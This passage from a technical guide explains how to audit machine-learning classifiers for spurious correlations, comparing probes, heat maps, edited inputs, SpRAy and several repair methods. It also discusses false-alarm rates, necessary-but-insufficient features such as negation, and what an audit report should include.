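At b = 0.9, the second round made the scores match the true motif, which determines the correct label, much more closely, but the network classified no more graphs correctly than before. An auditor who saw only the improved scores might conclude that the network now relied on the motif, although it still misclassified more than half of the test graphs.

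Cai and colleagues discuss the opposite split, where accuracy rises and AUC falls. They suggest that the network concentrates on fewer connections and gives some of the motif's connections low scores. This doesn't explain the GIN results. One possible explanation is that the base connections lose weight but don't disappear, so the second part can still use them. Another is that the second part trained on scores from a single round and handles the fainter graphs poorly. Further training to make the scores agree between rounds didn't help at b = 0.9, where accuracy was 42.5% and AUC was 80.1.

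The AUC measures how well the scores match the correct explanation, which the researchers know because they built the graphs. To test separately whether the scores describe the network's actual behaviour, an auditor could replace the base while keeping the motif and check whether the predicted label changes.

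## Judging whether a suspected correlation is real, used and spurious

An auditor may end up with a probe that detects a feature, a heat map that highlights it and an edit that changes the model's answer. These findings bear on three different questions, which are best taken in order:

1. Is the feature encoded in the model?
2. Does the output depend on it?
3. Is that dependence wrong for the intended use?

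Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use a dataset that shows why all three matter. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a classifier must sort into primordial and growing. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, so sorting by size alone would be right 82% of the time. Their classifier was right on 84.5% of test images overall but on only 48.1% in its worst group.

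A linear probe could show that this classifier encodes size. A failed probe wouldn't rule that out, because the network might encode size in a way that a linear probe can't read. To test whether the classifier uses size, the auditor could enlarge a primordial follicle without adding cell layers and see whether the classifier now labels it as growing. If it does, the probe is unnecessary, because a model can't depend on a feature it doesn't encode.

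Answering the third question takes someone who knows about follicles, and the answer can vary with the use. Sorting by size might be good enough for a rough count, but not for picking out the unusual follicles. The auditor should also define "spurious". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) says that researchers often use the term without a formal definition, and contrasts the causal definition with the view that no single word should predict the label.

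The methods differ in which question they can help with:

| Kind of probe | Access needed | Question it helps answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Internal representations, examples labelled for the feature | Encoded? | Detects a different feature that accompanies the suspected one |
| Input gradients and heat maps | Weights | Does the output depend on it? | Highlights a feature the model ignores, or misses one whose effect has levelled off |
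| Parameter gradients | Weights, a pair of competing answers | Which weights affect the choice? | Finds weights that matter to almost any choice |
| Reading the weights | Weights, a way to match them to concepts | Which features might the output depend on? | Misses concepts that are not on the list |
| Edited inputs | Outputs | Does the output depend on it? | The edit changes something else too |
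| Regenerated text with shared randomness | Usually logits, sometimes control of the sampler | Does generated text depend on it? | Treats the consequences of one changed word as separate effects |
| Self-explanations | Text | None without a further test | Gives a plausible but wrong cause |
| Accuracy by group | Outputs, labelled examples that break the correlation | Does the model fail where the correlation breaks? | The group is too small, or difficult for another reason |

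### False alarms among many candidates

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 candidate features, and the model relies on 20 of them. The test detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It therefore flags 16 features the model relies on and 49 it doesn't, so about three out of four flagged features are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct detections because the model ignores far more of the candidate features than it uses.

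A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if it is independent of the first:

| Stage | Features the model relies on | Features it ignores | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After a second, independent test | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| After a second test that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 13 | 25 | 34% |

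Requiring both tests also loses 7 of the 20 real features, so a feature that fails one of them isn't necessarily harmless.

Two tests are independent here if a false candidate that passes the first is no more likely than any other false candidate to pass the second. Tests that use the same generator usually aren't independent. If a language model softens the tone whenever it removes exclamation marks, every test based on its edits will attribute the effect of tone to punctuation. If two tests share a list of concepts, neither can find a feature that is missing from the list, so their agreement that nothing else is wrong adds no evidence.

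Tests that use the same list of patterns also share any mistakes in it. One pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava tested is described as "contradictory absolute terms", but its code only checks whether exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". The z-test and the edits both used this code, so agreement between them doesn't confirm the description. The ten patterns also overlap heavily. Three measure shared words, six involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length, so confirming nine of them for BERT is closer to confirming three suspicions than nine.

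Their method does include some good safeguards. The program that writes the edits and the one that checks them come from different model families, to reduce shared bias. The researchers also correct for the number of associations they test. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 pairs, so an uncorrected 5% threshold would pass about 26 by chance even if no pattern predicted any label. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which

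k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/516,

then accepts the k pairs with the smallest p-values. This aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted pairs below 5%. However, it controls false associations in the training data. It doesn't control false claims about what the model relies on.

Combining tests that can fail for different reasons is better than relying on one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies spurious correlations in the stored memories of AI agents, does this for correlations in data. One test checks whether an association disappears after accounting for a third variable. The other edits the dataset to break the suspected pathway. A correlation counts as spurious only if both tests indicate that it is. For a model, an auditor could combine results on edited inputs with accuracy on real, unedited examples where the correlation doesn't hold.

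### A 2026 test of finding and repairing shortcuts

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing a classifier and tested one way of finding the spurious correlation before the repair. They used five image datasets. Three have familiar shortcuts: background brightness in Squares, gender in CelebA Blond, and, in Camelyon17, the hospital, which is visible in the colour cast of the tissue images. The other two are CelebA Smiling, with a watermark whose opacity predicts the label, and the follicle dataset.

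All except the follicles came in two versions, one with two rare groups and one with only one, making nine settings in total. In these versions, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each setting, so the results may not carry over to pretrained models.

The researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find the shortcut. It makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps, and a person then decides what each group has in common. On Squares, the groups matched the true ones almost perfectly. On CelebA Blond, they got no usable groups in either version. For unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, SpRAy picked out 30 images, only six of them correctly. In five of the nine settings, the labels were good enough for a full comparison of repairs.

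Automatic grouping almost never worked, so even in these successful cases the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots after trying many settings. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could repeat the result. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which explanations failed to expose unknown signals.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries of other features the model relied on. In one class of the tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared only in that class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels for either feature and didn't investigate further. A test with a planted correlation can count such a finding as an error even if the model relies on the feature.

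The five repairs work as follows:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is last-layer retraining on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO is the worst-group training described earlier, here applied to the finished classifier.
- P-ClArC finds the shortcut's direction in the internal representation and removes it.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
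- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds false counterfactuals to the training data, with a teacher judging which counterfactuals are false.

The table shows the published test results averaged over the nine settings. The four methods that need group labels used correct ones. Average group accuracy weights the four groups equally.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Settings with the best average group accuracy |
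|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

The claim that explanation-based repairs do better held in eight of the nine settings, where the best method was RR-ClArC or CFKD. But CFKD had an important advantage, because only it could use a network trained on balanced data, which served as its teacher in place of a human expert. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable.

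RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC, as previously claimed, in eight of nine settings with correct group labels, but in only two of five with SpRAy's labels. For the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels lowered average group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. Such a repair can therefore make a model less accurate if the auditor has identified the wrong images.

The results for DFR are weak evidence against last-layer retraining. The recommended way to run DFR is on images held back from the original training, but here it had to reuse training images. On tasks other than the follicle one, it had only 32 images, and the classifier usually got them all right already, so there was almost no loss to reduce. On the follicle task, where it had 372 images, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

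Edited images can be hard to check, as CFKD's worst result shows. In the Camelyon17 version with one rare group, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The generated tissue looked plausible to the researchers, who lacked the expertise to tell what had gone wrong.

The study also shows that accuracy on a small group can be misleading. If a rare group has only two validation images, a model that is right on 30% of the group's images has a 9% chance of getting both right, so about nine in 100 such models would appear perfect. The researchers used groups of this size to choose between many versions of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, and the version that did best on the validation images sometimes did poorly on the test images. Accuracy on training images is no more reliable. In seven of the nine settings, the unrepaired classifier got every training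 image right, including all those that broke the correlation, yet its worst-group accuracy on new images was between 1.0% and 42.1%.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

In the follicle size example, the ideal classifier would ignore the suspected feature, but with language this is often the wrong goal. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient for the right answer.

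Negation is the main example. In "The acting is not good", a model has to use "not", because the review would be positive without it. But a review can contain "not" and still be positive, as in "not only good but brilliant". Likewise, "not" is essential to the contradiction between a sentence saying that a sum grows over time and one saying that it will not grow. But a model goes wrong if it predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears, regardless of the other words.

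Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to make the distinction exact:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label, among examples that have neither.

They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Suppose that replacing "not" changes the label of 90 out of 100 contradictions, while adding "not" turns 30 out of 100 other pairs into contradictions. Then "not" has a probability of necessity of 0.9, a probability of sufficiency of 0.3 and a spuriousness of 0.7. For a director's name, both probabilities would be near 0. This definition makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, as they acknowledge, so the probability of necessity is more useful for deciding whether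 the model should ignore a feature.

One of their artificial tasks makes it easy to calculate the harm of removing a feature. The input is a row of symbols, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two symbols match, or the symbol 2 appears somewhere. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The label is then 1 half the time whether or not a 2 appears, so the presence of a 2 doesn't predict the label on its own. But a model that uses both conditions can be right every time, and removing its ability to detect the 2 would reduce it to guessing.

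Their experiments with RoBERTa-large show a similar effect. They used INLP to remove one of two features from the internal representations of a model trained on sentence pairs. Removing a planted feature, an irrelevant pair of exclamation marks, made little difference to accuracy. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the minority group they measured. Overlap matters because replacing a shared word usually changes how two sentences are related, although many pairs with high overlap don't have the same meaning.

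Probing is also a poor way to check whether a repair has worked on such a feature, because a model that handles word overlap correctly still has to encode it. A probe recovered overlap with 90.5% accuracy from the ordinary model, and with 88.3% to 91.5% accuracy after one of three methods was used to reduce the model's reliance on it.

This view seems to contradict Ravuru and Srivastava, who call overlap and negation logically independent of the relation between two sentences. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group means by removing negation. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits must preserve the label, so "did not arrive" might become "failed to arrive", which removes the word but keeps the meaning. If such an edit changes a model's answer, the model depends on the wording, which is a fair sign of a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues replace "not" with another word that fits, which usually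 changes the meaning, so the model may be right to change its answer.

To find out whether a model relies too heavily on a necessary feature, the auditor should keep the feature and change the context so that the right answer changes. But the new context brings its own features, which can also cause errors. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs with high word overlap in which the first sentence does not imply the second. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set that also requires an understanding of constructions such as the passive. BERT-base scored 82.5% and 12.9%, respectively. An auditor who used only HANS would probably blame overlap for errors that are partly due to unfamiliar grammar.

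### What an audit report should state

A reader of the audit needs enough detail to work out how many of its findings could be false and what it could have missed. The report should state:

- the exact model, the auditor's access to it and the intended use;
- where the candidate features came from, how many there were and which ones nobody tested;
- the evidence for each of the three questions separately, with the number of examples and the size of each effect;
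- which tests shared a generator, a concept list or a set of images;
- who judged the dependence to be wrong, and whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary;
- the planted correlations on which the auditor first checked the method.

The planted correlations should resemble the suspected one. SpRAy was nearly perfect on background brightness but useless on gender, so its success on brightness would be a bad reason to trust it on gender. The auditor should also run the method on models without the planted correlation, which is the only way to measure false alarms. A few trials are not enough to estimate the detection and false alarm rates precisely. If a method finds the planted correlation in 16 of 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

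A report that finds no spurious correlation needs the same detail. If none of 60 edits changes the model's answer, the auditor can be 95% confident only that such edits change it less than about 5% of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on no spurious pattern in film reviews, but they tested only 13 of 20 selected patterns because the other seven appeared in too few examples. In a separate search of data on human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates for one type of task passed the statistical tests. The researchers point out that the data may contain no superficial signal of this kind, or may contain one that their rules can't express.

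An audit can miss a problem because of the form its candidates take. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly each predicted toxic comments. The top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups labelled in the dataset. Their own method found terms for six of the eight but missed "male" and "female". An auditor who tested only the ten insults could have reported that the model did not rely on identity terms without testing any identity terms.
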